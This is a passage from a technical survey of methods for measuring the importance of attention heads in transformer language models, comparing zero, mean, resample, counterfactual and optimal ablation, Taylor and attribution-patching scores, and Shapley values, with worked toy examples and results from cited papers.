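Li and Janson acknowledge two limits. Some heads may have no neutral value, because every output they could write carries specific information. A fitted constant may also activate a mechanism that the intact model does not use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, since keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. But GPT-2 small has dormant backups for the name mover heads on the task they chose for their main comparison, so this risk deserves more weight than they give it.

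### How far the rankings differed in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small on the name task, one at a time, with each of the six replacements. They then compared the ranking of the 156 components under each replacement with the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Average effect (KL divergence) | Optimal effect as a share of this one, median component |
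|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 0.0412 | 31.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 0.0296 | 88.9% |

For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant does about a ninth as much damage as replacing it with zeros. If the interpretation based on the theorem is right, most of the damage measured by zero ablation on this task comes from the zeros themselves.

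The median shares for mean and resample ablation differ by a factor of 1.9, close to the factor of 2 in the two-head example. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance when changes are small, so the simple formulas seem to hold fairly well for a typical component. The formulas also predict that both methods rank components in the same order. Both rankings agree almost equally well with the counterfactual ranking, but that alone doesn't show that they agree with each other.

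Zero ablation's 0.590 sets it apart from the other methods, but does not by itself show that it is wrong. Mean, resample and counterfactual ablation all keep most of the output that a head produces on every prompt of this kind. Zero ablation removes that output too, so it partly measures the effect of losing it. Counterfactual ablation is also an imperfect standard for comparison. Li and Janson point out that it leaks information, because the partner prompt shares most of its words with the original.

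The last two columns show a large disagreement that the correlation of 0.907 does not reflect. For the median component, the optimal effect is 88.9% of the counterfactual effect, but the average optimal effect is only 12% of the average counterfactual effect. Some components with large counterfactual effects must therefore have much smaller optimal effects. Researchers usually care most about these components, but a rank correlation over all 156 components gives them no extra weight.

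Li and Janson also looked for circuits by keeping some connections between components and ablating the rest. With 1,000 connections kept on the name task, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 88% lower loss than the best under resample ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation. The constants are trained to reduce this loss, so the first two gaps partly follow from the method. The gap with counterfactual ablation is more informative because the theorem does not guarantee it.

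Li and Janson's most interesting evidence concerns the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out by hand. Under the other replacements, a search found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss than the manual one, which would suggest that the manual analysis had missed most of what mattered. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Li and Janson conclude that misleading values from the ablated parts had made the manual circuit look bad. That is plausible, but the fitted constants could also narrow the gap by making up for what a mediocre circuit lacks.

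### Cases where the choice mattered less

Bair and colleagues repeated one of their zero-ablation results with means, for the five GSM8K heads of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Scores after removal (change in points) | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −36.3 ± 5.9 |
| Arithmetic | −60.2 ± 4.3 | −55.4 ± 9.4 |
| General benchmarks | −1.0 ± 0.8 | −1.0 ± 0.5 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over four random samples of the data used to find the heads. Mean ablation does slightly less damage than zeroing on both mathematics tests, but the differences are well within that spread, so the loss of mathematical ability is evidently not an artefact of using zeros. Zeroing five random heads instead lowered GSM8K scores by about 6%, with a standard deviation nearly as large.

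Bair and colleagues chose the five heads by zeroing random groups of heads, and then tried mean ablation only on those five. They would have missed any head that matters under mean ablation but not under zero ablation. The result shows that these five heads matter under both replacements, but not that the two methods would rank all 1,024 heads alike.

Whole rankings can also be compared in a much smaller model, a two-layer transformer with 16 heads and no feed-forward blocks. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) followed its heads through training in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. Their main measure, the refined local learning coefficient, estimates how complex a head's learned computation is. As a check, they also computed zero, mean and resample scores at many points.

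The three sets of curves had mostly the same shapes. An exception was one head in the second layer, whose zero-ablation score peaked partway through training while its other two scores did not. Resampling most clearly separated the types of head, such as those that copy repeated sequences and those that memorise common phrases. The final order of the resample scores was also very close to the order given by the complexity measure. But Wang, Hoogland and colleagues judged the practical differences small enough to use mean ablation by default.

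The model's small size may explain much of this agreement. A misleading replacement value causes errors in later computation, and in this model at most one attention layer follows any head. In GPT-2 small, a value written in the first layer passes through eleven more layers, each with a non-linear feed-forward block. Agreement in a two-layer model is therefore weak evidence of agreement in large ones.

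### When the mean fails to separate groups of heads

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, chose zero over the mean after trying both. They studied the heads that become active when a model learns to write long chains of reasoning, and asked whether removing them hurts performance in mathematics more than removing other heads. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, they mean-ablated five of these "reasoning heads" and, separately, five heads that had been active before the extra training. Each removal lowered the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 60 to about 50.

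They explain the difference between the methods by splitting a head's output into two parts:

h(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation removes a head's entire output, while mean ablation keeps the average output μ and removes only δ(x), the part that varies with the input. For μ to be accurate, the reference prompts used to compute it must resemble the prompt being tested. Such prompts are easy to find for the name task, where every prompt follows a template, but hard to find for open-ended mathematics, where prompts differ in length and content and the model may be at any stage of a long solution. An average over such varied text may not represent any of it well.

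Park and colleagues replace the outputs of a group of heads with zeros as a deliberately aggressive test of switching them off completely. They treat a large drop in performance as evidence that the model needs the heads only in the sense that it does worse without them. They leave resample, counterfactual and optimal ablation to future work.

Their doubts about the reference data are reasonable, but weak separation is a poor reason to reject a method, because the two groups may matter equally for that competition. Zeroing didn't separate them in the expected direction either. On the same competition, the score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 when the reasoning heads were zeroed and to 53.0 when the older heads were. On AIME 2025, the reasoning heads did matter more. Zeroing them lowered the score from 26.6 to 16.6, while zeroing the older heads lowered it to 23.3.

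A third example shows the risk of zeroing heads more clearly. When Park and colleagues zeroed heads from a circuit for answering trivia questions, the model scored 0 on all four of their benchmarks. Those heads may be essential to everything the model does, or they may write a steady value that later layers depend on, in which case zeroing them would break the model regardless of what information they carry about the question. Mean ablation of the same heads would help distinguish these explanations, even with imperfect reference data.

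### Why pruning usually uses zeros

Pruning deletes heads to make a model smaller or faster. Deleting a head has exactly the same effect on predictions as setting its output to zero, so a zero-ablation score directly measures the effect of pruning. Zero ablation also needs no reference data, which suits a model that has to handle any text after pruning. Its main drawback is that it removes any constant the head supplied, but this may be temporary, since the remaining weights may learn to supply that constant if training continues.

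Replacing heads with zeros can be a bad choice even for pruning if the model isn't trained further. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, cut GPT-2 small down to the parts needed for one task. Working from the last layer to the first, they ablated each component and permanently removed it if the KL divergence from the original model's predictions rose by less than a set threshold.

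One task was to predict the third letter of an acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO". Pruning with zero ablation could remove at most about 20% of the model's parameters, excluding embeddings, before accuracy collapsed, and repeated runs at the same threshold gave inconsistent results. Pruning with mean ablation removed 33% and kept 100% accuracy. The pruned model kept only two attention heads and all of its feed-forward blocks.

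Pruning with means replaces each removed head with a constant vector, which takes little storage. In GPT-2 small, the vector has 768 numbers, while a head has about 197,000 weights. The vectors for all the removed heads in a layer can also be summed into one. But a mean that differs by position needs a separate vector for each position. This is practical for short prompts of fixed length, like those García-Carrasco and colleagues used, but awkward for general text. A mean computed on acronym prompts may also be wrong for other text.

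The choice of replacement also affects which heads pruning keeps. When García-Carrasco and colleagues pruned models by replacing heads with their mean output, the pruned models kept only 20% of the heads that earlier manual work had identified for the acronym task, and 57% of those for the name task. They suggest that some of the missing heads had looked important under other replacements but can be approximated by their mean output. They also mention other possible causes, including the metric and the order of removal.

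Li and Janson describe pruning methods that train the replacement constant. These methods rescale a component's output h(x) to γh(x) + β and push γ towards zero during training. When γ reaches zero, only β is left, already fitted to keep the loss low. This is close to optimal ablation, but the purpose is to shrink the model rather than to score each head.

### Matching the replacement to the question

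Counterfactual ablation is well suited to finding which heads carry a particular detail, such as a name or a year. It holds most of the prompt fixed, so later components receive few contradictory inputs. Li and Janson cite two 2024 papers on patching practice, by Zhang and Nanda and by Heimersheim and Nanda, as recommending it. Its main weakness is that it needs a partner prompt, which takes human judgement to design and may not exist for a broad ability such as writing good prose.

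The choice of partner prompt also changes what the ablation measures. Exchanging the two names, as Ahmad and colleagues did, makes a name mover support the wrong answer. Replacing them with random other names makes it support neither candidate, which is closer to deleting its information. So two papers that both report counterfactual ablation on the name task can measure noticeably different effects.

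Resampling doesn't need partner inputs, and it replaces the head's output with one the head actually produces on another input, which avoids the problem of a mean that falls between two normal values. However, the random draws add noise and, as in the two-label classifier, the loss includes the harm done by a confident wrong output. Resampling is useful for testing whether a head's output matters at all on a task. If swapping in outputs from random other inputs changes nothing, the model is not relying on that head to tell the inputs apart, at least while the other heads are in place.

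Optimal ablation is suited to measuring how well the rest of the model could do without any information from the head. It takes the most compute, because every head needs its own training run. The constant also depends on the task data, so a score from one task is weak evidence of how well the same constant would do on another.

The mean is a sensible default when the prompts resemble one another, because it takes about as many runs as zero ablation. Running both is more useful than choosing one, because the difference between their effects can distinguish a head that supplies a constant from one that carries information. In the two-head example, the zero effect minus the mean effect is μ², which is 100 for head 1 and 0 for head 2. Real models are not linear, so the difference is only a rough guide for them.

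Head 31 in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the universal heads that Bair and colleagues found, would be a good test of how much the replacement value affects a head's rank. Zeroing it lowered programming scores by 47.0 points and general benchmarks by 13.2. In a small set of experiments, the head attended overwhelmingly to the token that marks the beginning of the text. In the first layer that token's value vector is the same for every prompt, so the head's output should be nearly constant. If so, mean ablation should do far less damage than zeroing did, and the head would rank near the top under zero ablation but much lower under mean ablation.

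## Gradient and Taylor-expansion scores

A gradient score predicts the effect of removing each head by assuming that the loss changes at a constant rate as the head's gate goes from open to closed. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every head.

### Deriving the score

Hold all the other gates at 1 and treat the loss on one example as a function L(ξ) of a single gate.

1. Taylor's theorem gives L(0) = L(1) − L′(1) + ½L″(c), where c is some value between 0 and 1.
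2. Dropping the last term, which is expensive to compute, leaves an estimate of the effect of removing the head: L(0) − L(1) ≈ −∂L/∂ξ.
3. The gate multiplies the head's output Attₕ(x), so by the chain rule ∂L/∂ξₕ = Attₕ(x)ᵀ ∂L/∂Attₕ(x). This is a dot product over every number in the head's output, at every token position.
4. Taking the absolute value on each example and then averaging over examples gives the first-order Taylor score:

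Iₕ = Eₓ |Attₕ(x)ᵀ ∂L(x)/∂Attₕ(x)|

Michel and colleagues (2019) used this score to rank heads. They note that it is equivalent to a score Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) derived in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* for feature maps, which are the outputs of single filters in an image-recognition network.

Backpropagation already computes ∂L/∂Attₕ(x), so each head's score takes only one more dot product. The gradient is the same vector for every head in a layer, because the layer adds their outputs. Suppose this vector is (−0.5, 0.2). A head that contributes (2, 1) has a slope of −0.8, so removing it should raise the loss by 0.8. A head that contributes (1, 3) has a slope of 0.1, so removing it should lower the loss by 0.1.

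The method only works with a measure whose first derivatives are not all zero at the intact model. This rules out some otherwise good measures, such as the KL divergence from the intact model's own predictions, which Li and Janson used for optimal ablation. That divergence is at its minimum of zero when every gate is open, so all its first derivatives are zero there and every head would get a score of 0.

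### Why the absolute value comes before the average

Closing a gate slightly has the same effect as shrinking the head's output matrix slightly. In a fully trained model, small changes to that matrix no longer lower the average training loss, so the signed slope of the loss with respect to each gate should average to about zero over the training data, however important the head is.

The slopes on individual examples still vary. If they follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. Molchanov and colleagues (2016) gave this as the reason to use absolute values, which they also found more informative in practice. By this reasoning, the score mostly measures how much a head's slope varies between examples, not how much the head helps on average. On a narrow task that differs from the training data, the signed average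 may be nonzero and can still be useful.

Taking the absolute value for each example separately needs no extra passes, because backpropagation keeps a separate gradient for each example in a batch. But the dot product sums over token positions before the absolute value is taken, so a head that helps at one position and hurts at another can score near zero.

Because the score is an absolute value, it also doesn't distinguish harmful heads from helpful ones. Molchanov and colleagues tested whether this matters for pruning by measuring the exact effect on the loss of removing each of the 4,224 feature maps in VGG-16, an image network. Accuracy stayed higher when they first pruned the maps with the smallest absolute effect than when they first pruned those whose removal lowered the loss most. They suggest that large changes together make the network unstable, even when each one is beneficial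 alone. This result supports using the absolute value for pruning, at least in that network.

### Normalising by layer

Michel and colleagues divided each head's score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer, following Molchanov's advice. If one layer's heads score 3 and 4 and another's score 0.3 and 0.4, both layers end up with 0.6 and 0.8. The order within each layer stays the same, but a head with a raw score of 0.4 now outranks one with a raw score of 3. Normalising therefore prevents a layer from having only low scores, even if the model could do without the whole layer.

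The original evidence for normalising the scores was strong. In a VGG-16 trained to recognise bird species, the raw scores had a rank correlation of 0.14 with the exact absolute effects across all layers. Normalising raised this to 0.73, the same as the average correlation within single layers. The raw scores ranked feature maps well within each layer, but their scale differed between layers.

However, VGG-16 has no skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. A transformer's residual stream is made of them. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) reports that the earlier normalisation fails in networks with skip connections and assumes all layers are equally important. The paper's newer score needs no normalisation, and its correlation with exact effects was above 0.93 in image networks that have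 skip connections. The case for normalising head scores in transformers is therefore weak, and a normalised ranking across layers should at least be compared with the raw one.

### Attribution patching

The Taylor score estimates the effect of zero ablation. With another replacement a, the gated output ξh(x) + (1 − ξ)a has the derivative h(x) − a with respect to ξ, so the estimated effect of closing the gate becomes

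(a − h(x))ᵀ ∂L/∂h(x)

Setting a = 0 gives back the Taylor estimate. Setting a to the head's output on another input gives attribution patching, which approximates the exact measurement, activation patching. With a matched input, activation patching is the same as counterfactual ablation.

The choice of a can reverse the sign of the estimate. The head above with contribution (2, 1) had an estimated effect of 0.8 under zero ablation. If it contributes (2, −1) on the matched input, then a − h(x) is (0, −2) and the estimate is −0.4. The gradient is the same in both cases, so storing it lets us try another matched input with only one more forward pass.

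Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass to score every component on a pair of prompts, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe in *AtP*. They take the gradient on the original prompt, whereas Li and Subramani take it on the altered prompt and estimate the effect of restoring the original output. The scores can differ because the gradient can differ between the two prompts. Li and Subramani also use relevance patching, which keeps the same product but changes the backward-pass rules to approximate exact patching better.

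### Gates, weights and plain gradient norms

Some papers compute Taylor scores from a head's weights instead of a gate. The two agree if the calculation uses the right weights and adds them up in the right order. A gate multiplies every weight w in the head's output matrix W by the same factor, because (ξW)r = ξ(Wr). Differentiating with respect to this factor gives

∂L/∂ξ = Σ w · ∂L/∂w

where the sum covers all the weights in W. In their 2019 paper, Molchanov and colleagues proved the corresponding result for image filters. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient-based Intra-attention Pruning on Pre-trained Language Models*, get a head's score from its output matrix in this way.

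Squaring each product before adding gives a different score. If a head had two weights, with products of 3 and −3, the gate's slope would be 0 but the sum of squares would be 18. The 2019 paper usually uses the sum of squares for weights. It found that scores that add the products first correlate very poorly with exact effects for large groups of weights, because gradients average to nearly zero after training. That method averages the gradient over a batch before squaring, so gradients of opposite sign cancel across examples, which taking the absolute value for each example avoids.

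Query and key weights don't belong in the sum. Setting them to zero makes every match score 0, so the head attends equally to all positions and still writes to the residual stream. A Taylor score that includes them therefore estimates the effect of something other than removing the head.

A plain gradient norm leaves out the multiplication by the output or the weights. If a head's output is (3, 0) and the gradient is (0, 2), the Taylor score is 0 and the gradient norm is 2. The norm indicates how much the loss could change if the output moved in the worst direction, but removing the head moves its output towards zero.

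*Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026) scores a head by multiplying the norms of the gradients for its query, key and value weights, each averaged over examples. It differentiates the length of the model's output vector, so it needs no labels, though it notes that the task loss would also work. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes in its queries and keys have almost no effect, so two of the three norms are close to zero. The head then gets a very low score even if the model depends on the information it copies from that token.

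### The five-head example

In the toy model, the slopes with all gates open are 0 for A, 0 for B, −1 for C, 0 for D and 0.5 for E. The Taylor scores are the absolute values of these slopes. The last column gives the gradient integrated along a path, as explained below.

| Head | Taylor score | Effect of removing it alone | Integrated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
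| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The Taylor score is right for C, whose term is linear. It misses D completely because D's term is curved, an error that single-head ablation does not make. It ranks E, which is harmful, above D, the head whose removal does the most damage. The score also gives A and B zero, as ablation does, because neither method detects redundancy.

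### Integrating the gradient along a path

One remedy is to measure the slope at many points instead of one. Set every gate to the same value α, raise α from 0 to 1, and average each head's slope along the way:

IGₕ = −∫₀¹ ∂L/∂ξₕ (α, …, α) dα

The minus sign gives helpful heads positive scores. A's slope is −4(1 − α), which averages to −2 along the path, so A scores 2. B and D also score 2 by the same calculation, while C and E have constant slopes and still score 1 and −0.5. The five scores add up to 6.5, which equals the rise in loss from closing every gate. This equality holds for any smooth loss, because integrating the slopes along the path gives the total change in loss.

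A and B get credit because both gates are partly closed along most of the path, and each head affects the output there. If only one gate moves while the others stay at 1, the integral equals the effect of removing that head alone, which is 0 for A and 2 for D. Two papers that report "integrated gradients" may therefore be measuring different things, depending on whether they turn heads down together or one at a time.

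Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) applied integrated gradients to attention heads in *Self-Attention Attribution*. For a BERT model trained on a classification task, they scaled all the attention weights in one layer from zero to their normal values in 20 steps. At each step, they computed the gradient of the right answer's probability with respect to each attention weight. They then multiplied each weight's normal value by its average gradient. A head's score is the largest of these products in its attention matrix, averaged over 200 examples. Twenty steps give a reasonable approximation. In the toy model, 20 steps placed the same way would give A a score of 1.9 instead of 2.

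They then pruned heads by this score and by the Taylor score. The results were generally competitive, with the clearest gap on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. With only 10% of the heads left, accuracy was about 60% with their score and about 40% with the Taylor score. The latter is little better than guessing, which gets about a third right because MNLI has three possible answers.

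Integration alone may not explain this result, because Hao and colleagues also used the probability of the right answer instead of the loss, kept the sign, and took a maximum over attention weights instead of a sum. Their path turns down one layer at a time, so it can reveal backups within a layer, but A and B would both still score 0 if they were in different layers.

### Where attribution patching goes wrong

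Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with exact patching in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives they tried, such as patching random groups. They recommend using it as a first filter, then applying exact patching to the components with the highest estimates. Correcting an overestimate this way takes only one extra run, but the second step may skip components whose estimates are too low.

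They traced many of these misses to saturated attention. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and the match score of the first is 5 higher than that of the second. The softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.993, and its slope there is only 0.0066. If patching a query changes the gap from 5 to −5, the weight falls by 0.99, but the linear estimate of the drop is only 0.07.

Their fix recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two forward passes. It greatly reduced the number of missed queries and keys in Pythia-12B on a prompt about which country a city is in. But it corrects only the estimates for patching queries and keys, so the ordinary estimate for patching a head's whole output still misses the effect when that output matters because it redirects a later head with saturated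 attention.

Gradient scores can also miss a head when its direct effect on the loss and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs and nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, the total is 0.5. A 10% error in the indirect effect, which turns −4.5 into −4.95, leaves an estimate of 0.05, ten times too small. Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a head, produces such opposing effects.

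To reduce the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. In a test on feed-forward neurons, the three worst misses that this corrected had direct effects of 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The first two ratios fit well with direct and indirect effects cancelling, but the third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. The fix helps less when scores are averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

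### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026) made a broader comparison in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, mostly on attention heads, in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They report the average absolute error of the estimates for the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The name task below is the one from the work on GPT-2's name movers, and in the fact task the model must supply a piece of knowledge.

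| Model and task | First-order | Second-order, 1 step | Second-order, 5 steps | Integrated, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |

The integrated scores here turn down one head at a time, so with enough steps they should match exact patching. The remaining 40.6% error on Gemma's facts is therefore hard to explain. Either the slope changes too sharply for ten steps to capture, or the exact and estimated effects differ for some reason other than curvature. The five-step correction leaves almost the same error, which suggests the second explanation.

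Errors of this size also change the ranking of heads. Zhang and Wang compare the rankings from attribution patching and exact patching using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of heads that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on facts. They call this a strong overall ranking, which seems generous at the lower end, where about one pair in three is in the wrong order.

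The top of the ranking can be more reliable than that. On GPT-2's name task, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 most important heads. The head it missed, 4.11, ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

Good results in one model don't guarantee good results in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. Their results for patching whole layers had a rank correlation of 0.972 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.097 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. This test is harder than most tests of head scores, because replacing a whole layer makes a bigger change than replacing a head.

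### Correcting the estimates

The obvious correction is to keep the next term of the Taylor expansion:

L(0) − L(1) ≈ −L′(1) + ½L″(1)

For D in the toy model, L″ is 4, so the estimate becomes 0 + 2 = 2, which is exact. A and B still get 0, which is correct for removing either one alone. The effect of removing both shows up in the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂ξA∂ξB, which is also 4. BERT has 10,296 pairs of heads, so measuring every mixed derivative would take too much computation for a score meant to be quick to calculate.

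Second derivatives take a lot of computation even for single heads. In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues found their implementation of an older second-order score 30 times slower than the Taylor score, though they noted that an efficient version might be only 50% slower. The second-order score was sometimes more accurate. For AlexNet, an image network trained on the large ImageNet collection, its correlation with exact effects was 0.72, compared with 0.55 for the normalised Taylor score. In 2019, they could not compute second derivatives in their ImageNet experiments because of memory limits.

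Zhang and Wang avoid storing the full matrix of second derivatives by computing the curvature only in the direction of the patch. This takes an extra backward pass for each head, so it loses the first-order score's main advantage. On models of 8 billion parameters or more, the one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task. Integrating each head's gradient over ten steps would have taken about 25 GPU-days.

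A single correction can also overshoot. In Pythia-410M, it raised the error on the name task from 22.3% to 47.5%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18.0%, but took five times as much computation.

Zhang and Wang save compute by correcting an estimate only when its second-order term is large relative to its first-order term. On GPT-2's name task, this gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every estimate, with 28% of the compute. The ratio of the two terms catches most bad estimates but also flags many good ones. At the recommended threshold in Pythia-410M, it caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that bad.

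A few exact measurements can also correct the remaining estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt, often with the same sign, so averaging over more prompts doesn't remove it. They patched some heads exactly on a set of calibration prompts and added each head's average error to its later estimates. On a fact task, this reduced the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, though they had patched only 13% to 18% of the heads exactly.

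The same correction increased the error by 52% for one of those models on the name task. The measurements came mainly from prompts where the estimates were large, and errors there may not be typical. Smaller errors didn't reliably improve the list of the ten most important heads, so this method is better suited to estimating effect sizes than to finding the top heads.

### Recomputing scores after each removal

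Even an accurate score describes the model only before any heads are removed. Removing one head changes the slopes of the others. In the toy model, removing A raises B's score from 0 to 4. Someone who recomputes the scores would therefore remove B last, while someone who uses the original scores might remove it next. But D still scores 0 after A is removed, so recomputing corrects for redundancy but not for curvature.

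Yang and colleagues update their scores as they gradually shrink a model during training. Each new score is a weighted average of the old one and an estimate from the latest batch, which reduces noise. They remove parts of heads as well as whole ones, so their results provide little evidence about how to rank whole heads.

*Greedy-Gnorm* is a more direct test. Guo and Sheridan remove the head with the lowest gradient-norm score, recompute all the scores and repeat. The head counts below are calculated from the parameter counts they report.

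| Model and task | Heads kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, financial sentiment | 27 of 144 | 96.8% | 90.1% |
| RoBERTa, sentiment of tweets | 139 of 384 | 87.8% | 86.4% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, language identification | 39 of 144 | 99.7% | 91.0% |
| ALBERT, MNLI | 9 of 12 (shared by all layers) | 84.5% | 77.8% |

With the same number of heads pruned, their method kept accuracy higher than pruning by attention entropy, a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention. It also generally did better than random pruning. Removing the highest-scoring heads first made accuracy collapse quickly, which is good evidence that the score reflects a head's importance.

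The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from recomputing. Guo and Sheridan calculated entropy only once, on the intact model, so the methods they compared differ in both the type of score and how often it is updated. A fair test would compare their score with the same score computed once. They did show that removing one head changes the gradients in other layers, which is necessary for recomputing to help but doesn't establish how much it helps.

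Recomputing the scores after each removal also loses most of the speed advantage over ablating each head once. Ranking all of BERT's heads this way takes 144 rounds of forward and backward passes, about as many as the runs needed for those ablations. Repeating the ablations after every removal would still take far longer, with more than 10,000 runs.

Accuracy is also an incomplete test of a pruned model. In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025) warn that common pruning methods can preserve accuracy while making a model's stated confidence less trustworthy. They use Taylor scores to prune heads from several copies of a model before merging the copies, and generally recommend further training after pruning by Taylor score.

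## Shapley values and other averages over many sets of removed heads

The effect of removing a head depends on which other heads are in place. One remedy is to average the effect over many sets of other heads. The best-known average of this kind is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members.

### Heads as players in a game

Let N be the set of all n heads, and let M(S) be the model's performance when only the heads in the set S are on. Held and Yang define the value of S as the improvement over a model with no heads:

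V(S) = M(S) − M(∅)

In the toy model, where lower loss is better, V(S) is 7.5 minus the loss, so all five heads together are worth 6.5.

Now start with every head off and switch the heads on one at a time in a random order. A head's marginal contribution is the change in V when its turn comes, and its Shapley value is the average of this contribution over all n! orders. Grouping the orders by the set S of heads that come before head h gives

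φₕ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × (V(S ∪ {h}) − V(S))

where the sum covers every set S that lacks h. The factor in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the heads in S come first. With five heads it is 1/5 for the empty set, 1/20 for each single head, 1/30 for each pair, 1/20 for each trio and 1/5 for all four others.

In the toy model, A contributes 4 if B is still off and 0 if B is already on. A comes before B in half of the orders, so A's value is 2, and so is B's. C, D and E each contribute a fixed amount regardless of order, so their values are 1, 2 and −0.5. The five values add up to 6.5. The Shapley value splits A and B's joint contribution of 4 equally between them, whereas single-head ablation gives each of them zero.

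For heads that depend on each other, the Shapley value is lower than the ablation effect. Suppose an induction head depends on an earlier head, and the two together lower the loss by 1 but neither lowers it alone. Removing either one raises the loss by 1, so the two ablation effects add up to 2, twice the pair's combined effect. Each head's Shapley value is 0.5.

Integrating the gradient along a path gave the same five numbers for the toy model as the Shapley value did. The two methods can disagree, because integration passes through partly closed gates and the Shapley value uses only fully open or fully closed ones.

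### Which axioms matter for ranking heads

The Shapley value is the only score that satisfies four axioms at once. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, state them for units of a neural network. Applied to heads, they are:

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Null player | A head that makes no difference to any set scores 0 |
| Symmetry | Two heads that make the same difference to every set lacking both get the same score |
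| Linearity | If a performance measure is a weighted sum of others, so are its scores |
| Efficiency | The scores add up to the value of the full set of heads |

The null player axiom usefully guarantees that a head with no effect in any set gets a value of 0. The converse does not hold, because a head that helps in some sets and hurts in others can also average 0.

Symmetry is reasonable for dividing credit but can be unhelpful for choosing which heads to keep. In the toy model, A and B both score 2, so keeping the three highest-scoring heads means keeping A, B and D, for a loss of 1.5. Keeping A, C and D gives a loss of 0.5. Scoring A at 4 and B at 0 would lead to the better set, but symmetry rules this out.

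Because of linearity, a head's score on a large dataset is the average of its scores on the individual examples, so researchers can compute scores for several languages separately and combine them later. The Taylor score lacks this property because it takes absolute values.

Efficiency lets each score be read as a share of the total, so A's score of 2 is its share of 6.5. Held and Yang criticise the gradient score of Michel and colleagues for violating efficiency. This is a weak objection if the scores are only used to rank heads, because doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Efficiency matters more for distinguishing the Shapley value from other averages, which can also satisfy the remaining three axioms.

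Ancona and colleagues, who advocate the Shapley axioms, found that the same unit in an image network could have a large positive value on some examples and a large negative one on others. They got better pruning results by ranking units by the mean plus twice the standard deviation of these values across examples, although this score violates the linearity and efficiency axioms.

### Estimating the values

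Calculating Shapley values exactly requires measuring the model's performance on all 2ⁿ sets of n heads. Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit at 15 to 20 units, far below BERT's 144 heads. Exact calculation is feasible when there are fewer components. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides one head's importance among its queries, keys and values, which takes only eight combinations.

For whole models, researchers sample random orders and average each head's contributions. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. In the toy model, A's contribution is 0 or 4 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 2, and reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 400 orders. In a model with 144 heads, 400 complete orders require 57,600 runs through the evaluation data, compared with 145 for removing each head once.

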